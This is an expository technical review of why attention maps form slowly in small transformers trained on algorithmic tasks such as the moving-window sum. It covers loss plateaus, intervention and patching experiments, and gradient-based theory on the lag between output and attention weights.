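# Why attention maps form slowly on algorithmic tasks, and whether the delay tracks task complexity

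## Attention maps, loss plateaus and the open question

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences of symbols, and almost all large language models are transformers. Its distinctive part, the attention layer, moves information from one place in the sequence to another. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. When small transformers are trained on problems with an exact rule, such as copying a list or adding two numbers, the loss often hardly moves for a long stretch, then drops quickly to nearly its best value. In experiments, much of this delay comes from attention, because the network is slow to learn which symbols each answer depends on. Researchers don't yet know why this takes so long, or whether it takes longer on harder problems.

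### Inside one attention layer

A transformer takes its input as tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and usually a single number in the tasks below. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and its position in the sequence. Attention mixes these vectors across positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues gave the operation its standard form in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

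From the vector $h_i$ at each position the layer computes three new ones, using three learned matrices: a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. Queries and keys serve for matching, while values carry the content. To get the strength of the link from position $i$ to position $j$, the layer takes the dot product of query $i$ and key $j$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and divides it by the square root of $d_k$, the length of those lists. This raw score is an attention logit, $s_{ij}$. A function named softmax then turns each position's logits into positive weights that sum to one:

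$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

If a position can read from three places with logits 2, 0 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Raising the 2 to 5 gives the first place 99 per cent of the weight. Equal logits give each place a third, and an untrained network typically starts near such an even spread.

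The sum in the formula stops at position $i$ because these networks predict the next token and must not use later tokens, a restriction called causal masking. The square root keeps the logits from growing with $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large logits push softmax into a region where the gradients, the slopes that training follows, become extremely small.

The whole table of weights $A_{ij}$ is the attention map. Row $i$ shows where position $i$ reads from. The layer uses that row to average the values, and a fourth learned matrix converts the average into the layer's output:

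$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

Larger models run many such units, or heads, side by side, each with its own map.

The four matrices fall into two pairs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the choice of which tokens a head reads from is completely separable from what the head does with the information. The query-key weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, affect the output only through the attention map, which determines where each position reads from. The output-value weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what happens to the information it reads. The paper illustrates the split with a thought experiment in which we run the network once, record its attention maps, then run it again with those maps frozen. In the simplified, attention-only networks the paper studies, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens,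 because all the nonlinearity is in the maps. The split also makes it sensible to ask whether a network has learned its map while the rest of it is still wrong, or the other way round.

Linear attention is the same layer without the softmax. Its attention map consists of the raw dot products $q_i \cdot k_j$, so the entries can be negative and need not sum to one.

### The moving-window sum

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied the long waits on a suite of small tasks, and did most of their work on one of them, the moving-window sum. The input is 16 numbers, each drawn at random from 1 to 16. A separator token follows, and the network must then produce 16 outputs. The first output copies the first input. Each later output adds two neighbouring inputs modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17:

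$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17 \quad \text{for } i \ge 2$$

For the inputs 5, 12, 9, 3, the first output is 5. The second is 5 + 12 = 17, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 17. The third is 12 + 9 = 21, which leaves 4, and the fourth is 9 + 3 = 12. The full sequence is 5, 12, 9, 3, separator, 5, 0, 4, 12.

The correct attention map can be drawn as a grid with a row and a column for each of these nine tokens. The network predicts each token from the position just before it, so the first output comes from the separator's row. That row needs one mark, in column 1, where the 5 is. The next three rows predict the remaining outputs and need marks in columns 1 and 2, columns 2 and 3, and columns 3 and 4. These marks form a band two cells wide that moves one column to the right with each row down, and the other cells in those rows stay empty. In the full task with 16 inputs,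 the correct map uses 31 of the 392 cells that causal masking leaves open in the rows that predict outputs, or about 8 per cent.

Reading only one number of the pair helps the network little. If it reads the 12 but not the 9, the third output is still equally likely to be any of sixteen values.

Gopalani and Hu trained about the smallest transformer that can do this task perfectly. It has one attention layer with one head, then an MLP (a small two-layer network that works on each position separately), then a final layer that scores the 18 possible tokens. Earlier work had attributed such plateaus to vanishing gradients in softmax, so they used linear attention to rule out that cause. They found that the plateau occurs with softmax too. Each training step used 256 newly sampled sequences. There are $16^{16}$ possible inputs, roughly 18 billion billion, so in practice none repeats. In this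 setup, called online training, the training and test losses are essentially equal.

In a typical run, the network very early gets the first output right, since that one is a plain copy, but gets most of the others wrong. A network that got the first output right and guessed the other fifteen would score about 12 per cent. The wrong answers are also repetitive, and within about 50 steps, some 80 per cent of outputs equal the output that follows them. Between roughly step 50 and step 150 the loss barely falls. Then it drops steeply to its optimum, and accuracy rises sharply at the same time. The optimum is above zero because the loss also covers the random inputs, which no network can predict. The attention map has no readable pattern before the drop but clearly shows the two-cell band after it.

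The flat stretch is called a loss plateau. When it ends in a sudden drop in training loss, the pattern is called abrupt learning. Gopalani and Hu saw the same pattern on running totals, multi-digit addition and several other tasks.

### Abrupt learning and grokking

Sudden learning in small transformers is easily confused with grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues first described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level, and barely rose before step 100,000.

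Grokking and abrupt learning both involve a plateau followed by a sudden improvement. In grokking, the plateau is in performance on unseen data, after the network has already fitted its training data. In abrupt learning, the network still performs badly on the training data too. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) frames the central puzzle of grokking as the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. That delay can't exist on the moving-window sum, because every training example is new to the network. Gopalani and Hu make the same distinction, on the grounds that grokking needs a fixed dataset and there is nothing to memorise when the data is always new.

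The size of the dataset can turn a sudden drop in loss into grokking. Grokking generally weakens as the dataset grows, according to the literature review in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025). *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* demonstrates the effect of dataset size with five-digit addition, which has about ten billion possible pairs of numbers. With plentiful data, a small transformer's training and test loss both drop suddenly. With only 700 examples and weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, the same task produces grokking. The write-up concludes that such sudden drops become grokking when data is limited and training uses regularisation, such as weight decay. It presents the curves with confidence but describes its explanation of them as fairly speculative.

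If that is right, an explanation of the plateau would be one part of a theory of grokking. The reverse is less straightforward, because explanations of grokking that rely on memorised examples, or on weight decay slowly removing them, do not apply to the moving-window sum. The network memorises nothing in that task, and Gopalani and Hu trained it without weight decay.

### What Gopalani and Hu left open

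By intervening on attention during training, they showed that slow learning of the attention map keeps the network on the loss plateau. In the discussion at the end of their paper, they leave open why networks learn the map so slowly on algorithmic tasks, and whether that slowness has to do with how "complex" a task intuitively seems.

Attention maps form slowly relative to the other parts of the same model. The plateau lasts a hundred steps or so, in a run that takes a few hours at most, which is hardly slow by machine learning standards. When Gopalani and Hu supplied the correct map from the start, the remaining layers learned quickly, without a significant plateau. When they supplied a finished MLP or finished embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens), the plateau remained.

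Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, saw a similar lag in a one-layer transformer that has to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, without being told which one. They trained all the weights together and tracked how far each group of weights had separated the target symbol from its nearest rival. The separation grew first in the output weights and later in the attention weights. They also list earlier studies that noticed the same lag. This fits the relative sense of "slow" well, but the order of the symbols is irrelevant in their task and their model has no information about position, whereas the attention map for the moving-window sum depends entirely on position.

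A cause that lengthens the plateau doesn't by itself explain why the loss then falls so sharply. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), an earlier study by Gopalani and Hu with Ekdeep Singh Lubana, made this point about the softmax explanation. The open question is about the length of the plateau.

The open question has two parts: why attention maps form slowly, and whether the delay tracks task complexity. Answering one may not answer the other. For the first part, something about the task, the architecture or the training method must give the query-key weights a weaker or later training signal than the rest of the network gets. A good explanation would identify this mechanism and predict how long its effect lasts.

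The second question is whether plateau length follows task complexity. Gopalani and Hu put "complexity" in quotation marks and do not define it. They raised the question because of their own results, in which copying or reversing a sequence produces only very brief plateaus. They suggest that reversing may be quicker than the moving-window sum because it is "easier", but that is an intuition about what people find easy, which might not matter to the mechanism behind the plateau. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, confirmed the attention bottleneck on a new task and found that difficulty depends on context length and on how sparse the correct map is, two factors that a person might give little thought to when judging how hard a rule is to understand.

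The comparison between reversing and summing also changes two things at once. Reversing needs one input per output and no arithmetic, while the moving-window sum needs two inputs for nearly every output and addition modulo 17. The experiment with the ready-made map showed that the network learns the arithmetic quickly once the map is in place. But the arithmetic could still delay the map itself, because the network gains little from attending to the right pair of numbers until its later layers can use them.

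## Experiments showing that the attention map holds up learning

Gopalani and Hu tracked the attention map during ordinary training, then altered it. They found that the map starts to improve well before the loss does, and that changing the map changes how long the loss plateau lasts. Baherwani and colleagues later ran a related test on language models.

### Hidden progress on the plateau

Gopalani and Hu trained their one-layer, one-head network with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, at a constant learning rate of 0.0001. To follow the map they defined an attention progress measure, the share of total attention weight that falls on the positions the correct map uses:

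$$\text{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of correct cells, in this task the two-cell band. The formula uses absolute values because linear attention can produce negative weights. A map with its weight spread evenly over the open cells of the output rows would score about 0.08, and one with all its weight on the band would score 1.

During training the measure climbs from near 0 to near 0.8 without falling back. It rises noticeably between about step 50 and step 150, while the loss barely moves, so the network is making progress during the loss plateau.

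One reason may be that the measure counts each correct cell separately, while the network needs both cells of a pair. A map with all its weight on the left-hand number of every pair would get a perfect score, but the network would still perform at chance on fifteen of the sixteen outputs.

### What the network outputs in the meantime

During the plateau, the network usually has a partial solution that gets the easier outputs right and the rest wrong. For running totals, as for the moving-window sum, the easy output is the first one. When rearranging a list into a given order, the network outputs the right numbers in the wrong order. When adding two numbers of up to four digits, it early on gets the leading digit of the sum right, which is 0 or 1 depending on whether the total reaches 10,000.

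Although the leading digit in principle depends on every digit of both numbers, knowing roughly how big the numbers are is usually enough to guess it. Knowing their rough size doesn't help with a sum modulo 17.

The 80 per cent repetition rate on the plateau is far above normal. In correct answers to the moving-window sum, only about 6 per cent of outputs equal the next one, because that requires the two inputs on either side of a shared neighbour to match. Gopalani and Hu call this excess "repetition bias". To check whether the network learns it from repetitions in the training data, they looked at their running-totals task, where consecutive outputs are never equal. The network didn't produce runs of one token there, but it still drew its outputs from only a few tokens. Repetition seems to be easy to learn. On a task whose sixteen outputs are all copies of the first input, the loss fell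 with no noticeable plateau.

Something similar happens to the hidden states, the vectors the network computes for each position on the way to its output. Gopalani and Hu compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity between pairs of output positions, excluding the first position, rises quickly to about 0.95 early in training and falls again as the network learns the task. They call the high similarity representation collapse. It is absent at initialisation and arises in the attention layer, where the input vectors stay distinct but the output vectors are almost parallel and quickly grow longer.

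This is roughly what we would expect from an unformed map. If every output position reads from all the inputs about equally, each receives about the same average, so the later layers have little information to distinguish one position from another.

The collapse also occurs in real language models. Gopalani and Hu looked at early checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from four models in the open Pythia family, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The similarity began between 0.4 and 0.65 and passed 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and fell to 0.43 by step 600.

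In the moving-window sum, collapse looks more like a symptom of the missing map than the cause of the wait. Collapse could in principle cause the wait, since a network can't give different answers from identical vectors, but there is some evidence against this from a different kind of network. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) compares two training methods on a synthetic task. Networks trained by ordinary backpropagation spent a similar time on the plateau without fully collapsing, so collapse did not set the plateau's length there.

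### Changing the map during training

The attention map improves before the loss drops, but this order does not prove that the map was delaying the drop. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, warn that progress measures are only correlational, because a quantity can improve during training without affecting how the rest of the network learns. They recommend intervening throughout training, and Gopalani and Hu did so in two ways.

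In one set of runs, the attention weights at the correct positions were multiplied by a constant from a chosen step onwards, for every output except the first. If the weights start out even, multiplying the correct ones by 10 raises their share of the total from 8 per cent to about 45 per cent, and multiplying them by 0.2 lowers it to about 2 per cent.

With a factor of 10 from the first step, the network learned faster, and the similarity between hidden states peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. When the boost began at step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity dropped immediately, and the network then solved the task. With factors of 0.5 and 0.2, the network stayed collapsed and repetitive for much longer and took much longer to learn.

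An effect that runs in both directions is good evidence of cause. There is a complication, though, because the factor does two jobs at once. If the layer uses $\tilde A_{ij} = c A_{ij}$ in place of $A_{ij}$, then the gradient of the loss $L$ changes too:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = c \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde A_{ij}}$$

For the same effect on the layer's output, a factor of 10 makes the training signal through the correct cells ten times as strong. The network gets both a better map and a stronger signal to improve it, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

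The other set of runs avoids this problem because the attention map isn't trained. Gopalani and Hu took parts from a trained network, froze them, and trained everything else from a random start.

| Trained parts supplied and frozen | What happened to the plateau |
|---|---|
| Query-key weights, with embeddings | No significant plateau; similarity reached about 0.45 |
| Query-key and output-value weights, with embeddings | No significant plateau, and slightly faster learning; similarity reached about 0.15 |
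| MLP | Plateau remained |
| Embeddings | Plateau remained |

Query-key weights compute dot products from the embeddings, so they are of little use without the embeddings they were trained with. Gopalani and Hu therefore supplied both, along with the normalisation step before the attention layer. Trained embeddings didn't remove the plateau without the query-key weights, so removing it depended on those weights. The output-value weights mattered less for speed, but the lower similarity in the second row suggests that they contribute to the collapse.

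The MLP result is harder to interpret. A trained MLP is fitted to the outputs of the old embeddings and attention layer, and in this run those parts started again from scratch. Singh and colleagues showed that this kind of mismatch can matter a lot. When they gave a new network the finished first layer of an earlier one, it learned far more quickly if both networks had begun from the same random weights. So a trained MLP could fail to help only because it doesn't match the new embeddings and attention layer. The top row of the table is stronger evidence that the MLP isn't the slow part, because there an untrained MLP learned quickly once it had the right map.

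### Patching attention maps into Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same bottleneck in Pythia, where no one can write down the correct attention map in advance, as they can for a toy problem like the moving-window sum. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs from different random starts at each size.

Baherwani and colleagues tested four capabilities: copying a string, completing a word that appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification. In the last task, the prompt mentions Mary and John, describes John giving something away, and stops just before the recipient's name. Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token, and a capability counted as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model gave that token the highest probability. Some of the smaller models never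 learned the copying task. All twenty runs at the two largest sizes did, at quite different points in training, with an abrupt jump in the probability of the correct token.

For each run they compared that checkpoint with the one before it. They ran the later model on the prompt and recorded its attention maps. Then they ran the earlier model on the same prompt, but replaced one head's map with the later version. If the head's map is $A$ and its values are $V$, the swap changes its output from $AV$ to $A'V$, where $A'$ is the later model's map. Everything else, including the values and the MLPs, still comes from the earlier model.

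They ranked the heads by how much each swap raised the probability of the correct token. They excluded any head whose attention to the opening token had grown at every position, since heads often attend to that token when no other token is useful. Swapping in the maps of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the jump between the two checkpoints. Swapping more heads recovered more, so the capability depended on several heads that had learned complementary patterns.

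Patching between Pythia checkpoints gives the best evidence so far that the bottleneck exists outside toy tasks, but that evidence covers only a short stretch of training. After the first 512 steps, the checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, in a run of 143,000. Patching between neighbouring checkpoints shows that new attention maps account for most of the final jump. It doesn't show that the maps were the only thing missing 20,000 steps earlier, when the values and MLPs may not have been ready either. The ranking also used the same prompt as the final test, which makes a large recovery more likely.

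Baherwani and colleagues checked whether different prompts pick out the same heads. For the copying task in the 410-million-parameter model, the top-16 sets for two prompts had on average 23 per cent of their combined heads in common, compared with about 5 per cent by chance. Most of the heads therefore still depended on the prompt. In one run the overlap was 7 per cent, hardly better than chance. Emergence times for the same task also varied between prompts. Baherwani and colleagues tested only elementary capabilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether the result holds for anything more sophisticated.

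In an earlier experiment, from *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, transplanting trained attention weights too soon did not reduce the error. The task was to fill in missing entries in a seven-by-seven table of numbers, generated so that the visible entries constrain the missing ones. In the original training run, the loss dropped suddenly at about step 15,000. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu put the final query, key and value weights into the network as it had been at step 4,000, and its error on the missing entries stayed at about 0.22. At that stage the network made almost no use of attention. Making every attention map uniform hardly changed its output, but doing the same after training raised the error from 0.013 to 0.218.

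The transplanted weights may have failed because they no longer matched the embeddings around them, or because the later layers had not yet learned to use attention's output. In either case, a good map helps immediately only if the rest of the network can already use it. In the moving-window sum, the other layers also had to train after Gopalani and Hu supplied the map, but this didn't take long.

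### How much a supplied map gives away

Supplying the correct map also gives the network information it would otherwise have to learn. In the moving-window sum, each of the fifteen outputs depends on two of the sixteen inputs, and the map identifies the right pair out of 120 possible pairs. The network then has to learn only one addition table with 256 entries, which is the same at every position.

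In the Pythia tests, the attention map can nearly determine the answer by itself. One of the heads that mattered for the Mary-and-John sentence put much of its attention on "John" before the capability emerged, and most of it on "Mary" afterwards. Baherwani and colleagues compare it to a type of head that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 and that copies the name it attends to. If this head works the same way, its later map already selects the correct answer, so patching that map in should help.

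Faster learning after such a large hint isn't surprising. It would be more convincing to show that attention is slow to learn without giving any of it away, as an experiment in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* does. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu took the trained table-completion network, reset one type of component to random values, and retrained only that component with the rest frozen at its trained values. The MLPs and the token embeddings recovered with no visible plateau. The attention layers again went through a plateau and a sudden drop, although the drop came earlier than in normal training. The position embeddings, the vectors that encode where each entry sits in the table, were the slowest, with a drop just before step 40,000. Attention needs those vectors to find the right row and column, so this result also suggests that the attention map holds up learning.

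The attention map depends on the vectors that enter the layer, including their position embeddings, as well as on the query-key weights that compare them, so a map can form slowly for reasons other than slow learning in those weights. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly when only their embeddings and output layer were trained. Readable attention patterns appeared even though the query-key weights stayed random.

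Some networks can learn a task without the "correct" attention map. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained larger transformers with every attention map replaced by a fixed random table. These networks learned to add ten-digit numbers, and to add modulo 599, with 100 per cent accuracy. In these problems the relevant digits are always in the same places, so the later layers can learn to unscramble a fixed mixture. The networks failed when the relevant position changed from one input to the next. On a task that required looking up one of up to thirty stored items, their accuracy was 11 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary transformer. When Dong and colleagues froze only the query-key weights, so that the map could still respond to the input, accuracy on this task was 97 per cent.

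These results concern what a network can eventually learn, not how long it takes. They still weaken the idea that a network must find one particular sparse map before it can make progress. The attention progress measure tracks the solution that small transformers settle on for the moving-window sum, so a network could solve the task another way and score badly on it.

Plateaus also occur when attention isn't learning anything. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a system in which a small MLP learns to convert image data into a form that a frozen network can use. The attention weights were frozen too, yet the loss still sat between roughly 0.95 and 0.80 before falling to 0.5 within 40 to 50 steps. The paper attributes this plateau to the MLP, though changing which tokens could attend to which still affected its length. A plateau followed by a sudden drop is therefore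 not enough to show that an attention map is forming slowly, and each new task needs its own interventions to test this.

### When two parts wait for each other

Freezing one part of a network can also give misleading results when several parts have to learn together. Singh and colleagues studied this in a two-layer transformer that sees two labelled images, then a third that matches one of them. To label the third image, the network has to find its match and copy that image's label. It does this with an induction head, an attention head in the second layer that relies on heads in the first layer to link each label to the image just before it. For a long time the network guesses between the two labels, and then its accuracy rises abruptly to almost 100 per cent.

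They held different steps of this computation at their correct values throughout training. A perfect attention map for one first-layer head barely changed the sudden drop in loss. A perfect map for the induction head, which left the network only the copying to learn, removed the plateau and made the loss curve smooth. So far this agrees with Gopalani and Hu. But supplying the copying step and leaving the network to learn the maps also helped a lot. A small plateau remained, followed by a drop that lasted about 50,000 iterations instead of 200,000.

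Singh and colleagues account for this with a toy model in which the output is a product of separately learned parts. It is easiest to see with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, whose product should equal 1. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$, gradient descent changes them at these rates:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab)$$

If $a$ and $b$ both start at 0.01, each changes at a rate of about 0.01, so they barely move for a long time. Setting $b$ to 1 raises the rate for $a$ to 0.99, and setting $a$ to 1 does the same for $b$. Either change removes the plateau, so an experimenter who tried only one would conclude that the number they had set was the bottleneck. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) raises the related concern that freezing blocks of parameters can hide how the value and attention weights develop together.

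A longer plateau on a harder task doesn't necessarily mean that the attention map forms more slowly. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of possible labels, the network took longer to learn the task, but the extra time went into learning to copy the label. The network learned to find the matching image as quickly as before.

In the moving-window sum, the attention map and the output-value weights could be a pair like $a$ and $b$, since the attention layer multiplies one by the other. Gopalani and Hu supplied the output-value weights only together with the query-key weights. Without a run that supplies the output-value weights alone, we can't tell whether the map would form slowly anyway or is slow partly because those weights haven't been learned yet. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that this kind of dependence may partly explain abrupt learning, because attention in their model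 gets no signal about the target symbol until the output layer has become informative. In the table-completion network, however, the attention layers went through a plateau even when every other part was already finished, so a delay in the later layers can't fully explain the plateau there.

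## Why attention weights get little training signal at first

Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that attention can't learn much until the output layer is informative. This follows from the gradient of the loss with respect to a single attention logit. Attention also learns slowly at first because its layer multiplies several weight matrices together. When they all start small, each one slows the growth of the others.

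### The gradient for one attention logit

Position $i$ receives a weighted average of the values, $m_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j = W_V h_j$. The loss $L$ has gradient $u_i$ with respect to $m_i$, so moving $m_i$ in the opposite direction lowers the loss. In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) use $u_i$ to derive the gradient with respect to the logits.

Because $m_i$ is a sum, changing one attention weight changes the loss at the rate

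$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = u_i \cdot v_j$$

The weights must add up to one, so raising the logit $s_{ik}$ raises the weight on position $k$ and lowers all the others. For softmax the exact rates are

$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}} = A_{ij}(\delta_{jk} - A_{ik})$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two and adding up over $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ik}} = A_{ik}\; u_i \cdot (v_k - m_i)$$

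So the gradient depends on how the value at position $k$ differs from the average value that position $i$ receives. If the difference points in a direction that lowers the loss, gradient descent raises the logit. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same rule and identifies it with a standard reinforcement learning update that makes an action more likely when its reward is above the current average.

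Suppose three tokens have equal attention weights and scalar values of 0.6, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.2. Suppose also that raising the average would lower the loss, with $u_i = -1$. The gradient for the first logit is then $\frac{1}{3} \times (-1) \times 0.4$, or about −0.13, and for each of the others it is about +0.07, so gradient descent moves attention towards the first token. If all three values were 0.2 instead, the average and the error would be the same, but all three gradients would be zero because moving attention between the tokens would not change the average.

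The values differ in a useful way only if the output-value weights make them differ. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $o_i$, and $\bar h_i$ the attention-weighted average of the input vectors. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ik}} = A_{ik}\; g_i^\top\, W_O W_V\, (h_k - \bar h_i)$$

In a new network, $W_O W_V$ is random. Because it isn't zero, each training example produces a gradient on the attention logits, but the gradient's direction has little to do with which token is relevant, and over many examples the gradients mostly cancel. In a copying task, they begin to agree once $W_O W_V$ has learned to map the vector for a 5 to a higher output logit for the answer 5.

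The factor $A_{ik}$ weakens the signal further. If attention is spread evenly over $T$ tokens, this factor equals $1/T$. In the moving-window sum, the positions that predict outputs can attend to between 17 and 32 tokens, so with softmax the factor would start between 3 and 6 per cent. When all the other tokens have the same value, the gradient for the relevant token is proportional to $A_{ik}(1 - A_{ik})$, which is about eight times larger at a weight of one half than at 1/32. With 1,000 tokens, it would be about 250 times larger at one half than at the starting weight of 1/1,000.

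Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop that helps explain why learning speeds up once it starts. In this loop, a position attends more to a helpful value, training adjusts that value more to suit the positions that use it, and the value then receives still more attention.

The $1/T$ factor can't by itself explain why attention lags behind the other weights, because it slows them too. The gradient for a value, $\partial L / \partial v_j = \sum_i A_{ij} u_i$, contains the same attention weights. The factor is also absent from linear attention, where the gradient for an entry of the map is $g_i^\top W_O W_V h_k$, yet the plateau still occurs. In both kinds of attention, the gradient for the map depends on $W_O W_V$.

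### A proof for one simple task

Han and Ghoshdastidar proved theorems about this dependence. Their main task is to detect an unknown symbol $s$ in a string drawn from an alphabet of $d$ symbols. String lengths have no upper limit and average $d-1$, so exactly half the strings contain $s$.

The model has one attention logit $\alpha_i$ and one output weight $\beta_i$ for each symbol. A special token reads the whole string, and $\gamma_i$ is the share of its attention that falls on symbol $i$, counting all copies of the symbol together. The prediction is

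$$f = \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1$$

and the target $y$ is 1 for strings that contain $s$ and −1 for the rest. The ideal solution sets $\beta_s = 2$ and the other output weights to zero, with $\alpha_s$ so large that a single copy of $s$ gets almost all the attention.

Neither set of weights can solve the task without the other. With even attention and $\beta_s = 2$, a string of 49 symbols that contains $s$ once gives the wrong output, $2/49 - 1$, or −0.96. Raising $\beta_s$ to 98 fixes that string, but then the one-symbol string $s$ gives 97. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that for any fixed attention weights, there is a target symbol for which no choice of output weights brings the loss near zero. They prove the same for fixed output weights and any choice of attention weights.

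For a single string with squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$, the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \beta_i} = (f-y)\,\gamma_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha_i} = (f-y)\,\gamma_i \Big(\beta_i - \sum_j \beta_j \gamma_j\Big)$$

They differ only in the bracket, which compares one output weight with the average. If all the output weights are equal, the attention gradient is exactly zero, but the output gradient is not.

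The first theorem concerns a training schedule that works for some networks without attention, in which the early layer takes one gradient step and only the output layer is trained after that. The transformer starts with uniform attention and arbitrary output weights, takes one attention step of any size, and then gets the best possible output weights for the resulting attention. For at least one target symbol, the loss still can't fall below a fixed positive number.

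The proof compares the gradient on the target's own logit across all $d$ possible targets. These $d$ gradients sum to zero, so for at least one target the attention step fails to raise that target's logit. The changes to the logits within a run also sum to zero, so the other symbols keep at least an average share of the attention. In a good fraction of long strings, a single copy of the target then gets less than $4/d$ of the attention, and adding it to the string hardly changes the prediction. A very large output weight could make up for this, but it would ruin the predictions for strings made up only of the target.

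The theorem covers only a single attention step and guarantees failure for only one target. Its lower bound on the loss is also tiny, at 1/6912. The failure was much larger in the experiments. With 50 symbols, this schedule reached an average test accuracy of 76 per cent, compared with 86 per cent from training only the output weights. The early attention step lowered accuracy because it moved attention in the wrong direction.

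The second theorem gives a training schedule that succeeds for every target. The schedule takes one step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, and then trains the output weights further. All weights start at zero, so the network first predicts −1 for everything and is wrong only on strings that contain the target. On average, those strings contain more copies of the target than of any other symbol. With 50 symbols, the first output step raises $\beta_s$ about twice as much as any other output weight. The bracket in the attention gradient is now positive for the target, and a single large step puts almost all the attention on the target. The last phase raises $\beta_s$ to about 2.

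That attention step has to be very large, and in the theorem its size grows with roughly the square of the alphabet size. In the experiments the step size was 500, compared with about 17 for the single output step and 1 for ordinary training, which updates both sets of weights together. Under ordinary training, attention began to favour the target noticeably at step 31 and had nearly finished shifting to it by step 127.

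### Results on six tasks

Han and Ghoshdastidar then tried the schedules on five more tasks. Two vary the first task by requiring the string to contain at least one of two unknown symbols (OR) or both (AND). In "even pairs", the network must determine whether "ab" and "ba" occur an even number of times in total in a string of up to ten a's and b's, which is the same as checking whether the first and last letters match. In the in-context bigram task, the network must find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In single-location regression, only one of ten positions contains the information needed to predict a number.

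The table gives averages over 50 random starts. The figures are test accuracy, except in the last column, which shows test loss.

| Training schedule | One symbol | OR | AND | Even pairs | In-context bigram | Single-location regression (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
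| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Output, then attention | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

On every task except AND, the output-attention-output schedule matches ordinary training and the attention-first schedule falls well short.

AND needs at least two attention heads, because one head can't attend to the two symbols separately. Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads and trained attention for 1,250 steps instead of one, because a single step did not make the heads attend to different symbols. The three-phase schedule still reached only 93 per cent, about the same as training attention alone. Usually one head learned to attend to its symbol and a second did so only weakly. They suggest that with four heads and random output weights, some head often favours one of the target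 symbols by chance from the start, so its attention gets a useful gradient immediately. If that is right, the proofs matter most for narrow networks, and a model with many heads may depend much less on the output weights learning first.

Even pairs is a partial exception. The three-phase schedule works perfectly, but under ordinary training the output weights lead only briefly before attention grows just as fast and finishes first. Agarwal and colleagues likewise report that attention often settles fairly early while the values continue to improve. The gradient formula fits both findings because it implies only that attention starts late. Once the values differ enough to guide it, attention can overtake them.

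These experiments differ greatly from the moving-window sum. The bigram model starts with its first attention layer already fixed in the correct form, and the one-symbol, OR and AND models have no information about position. The models also merge the query and key weights into one set of attention parameters. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reports a finding by Yedi Zhang and colleagues that merged and separate query-key weights can produce markedly different learning trajectories in linear attention.

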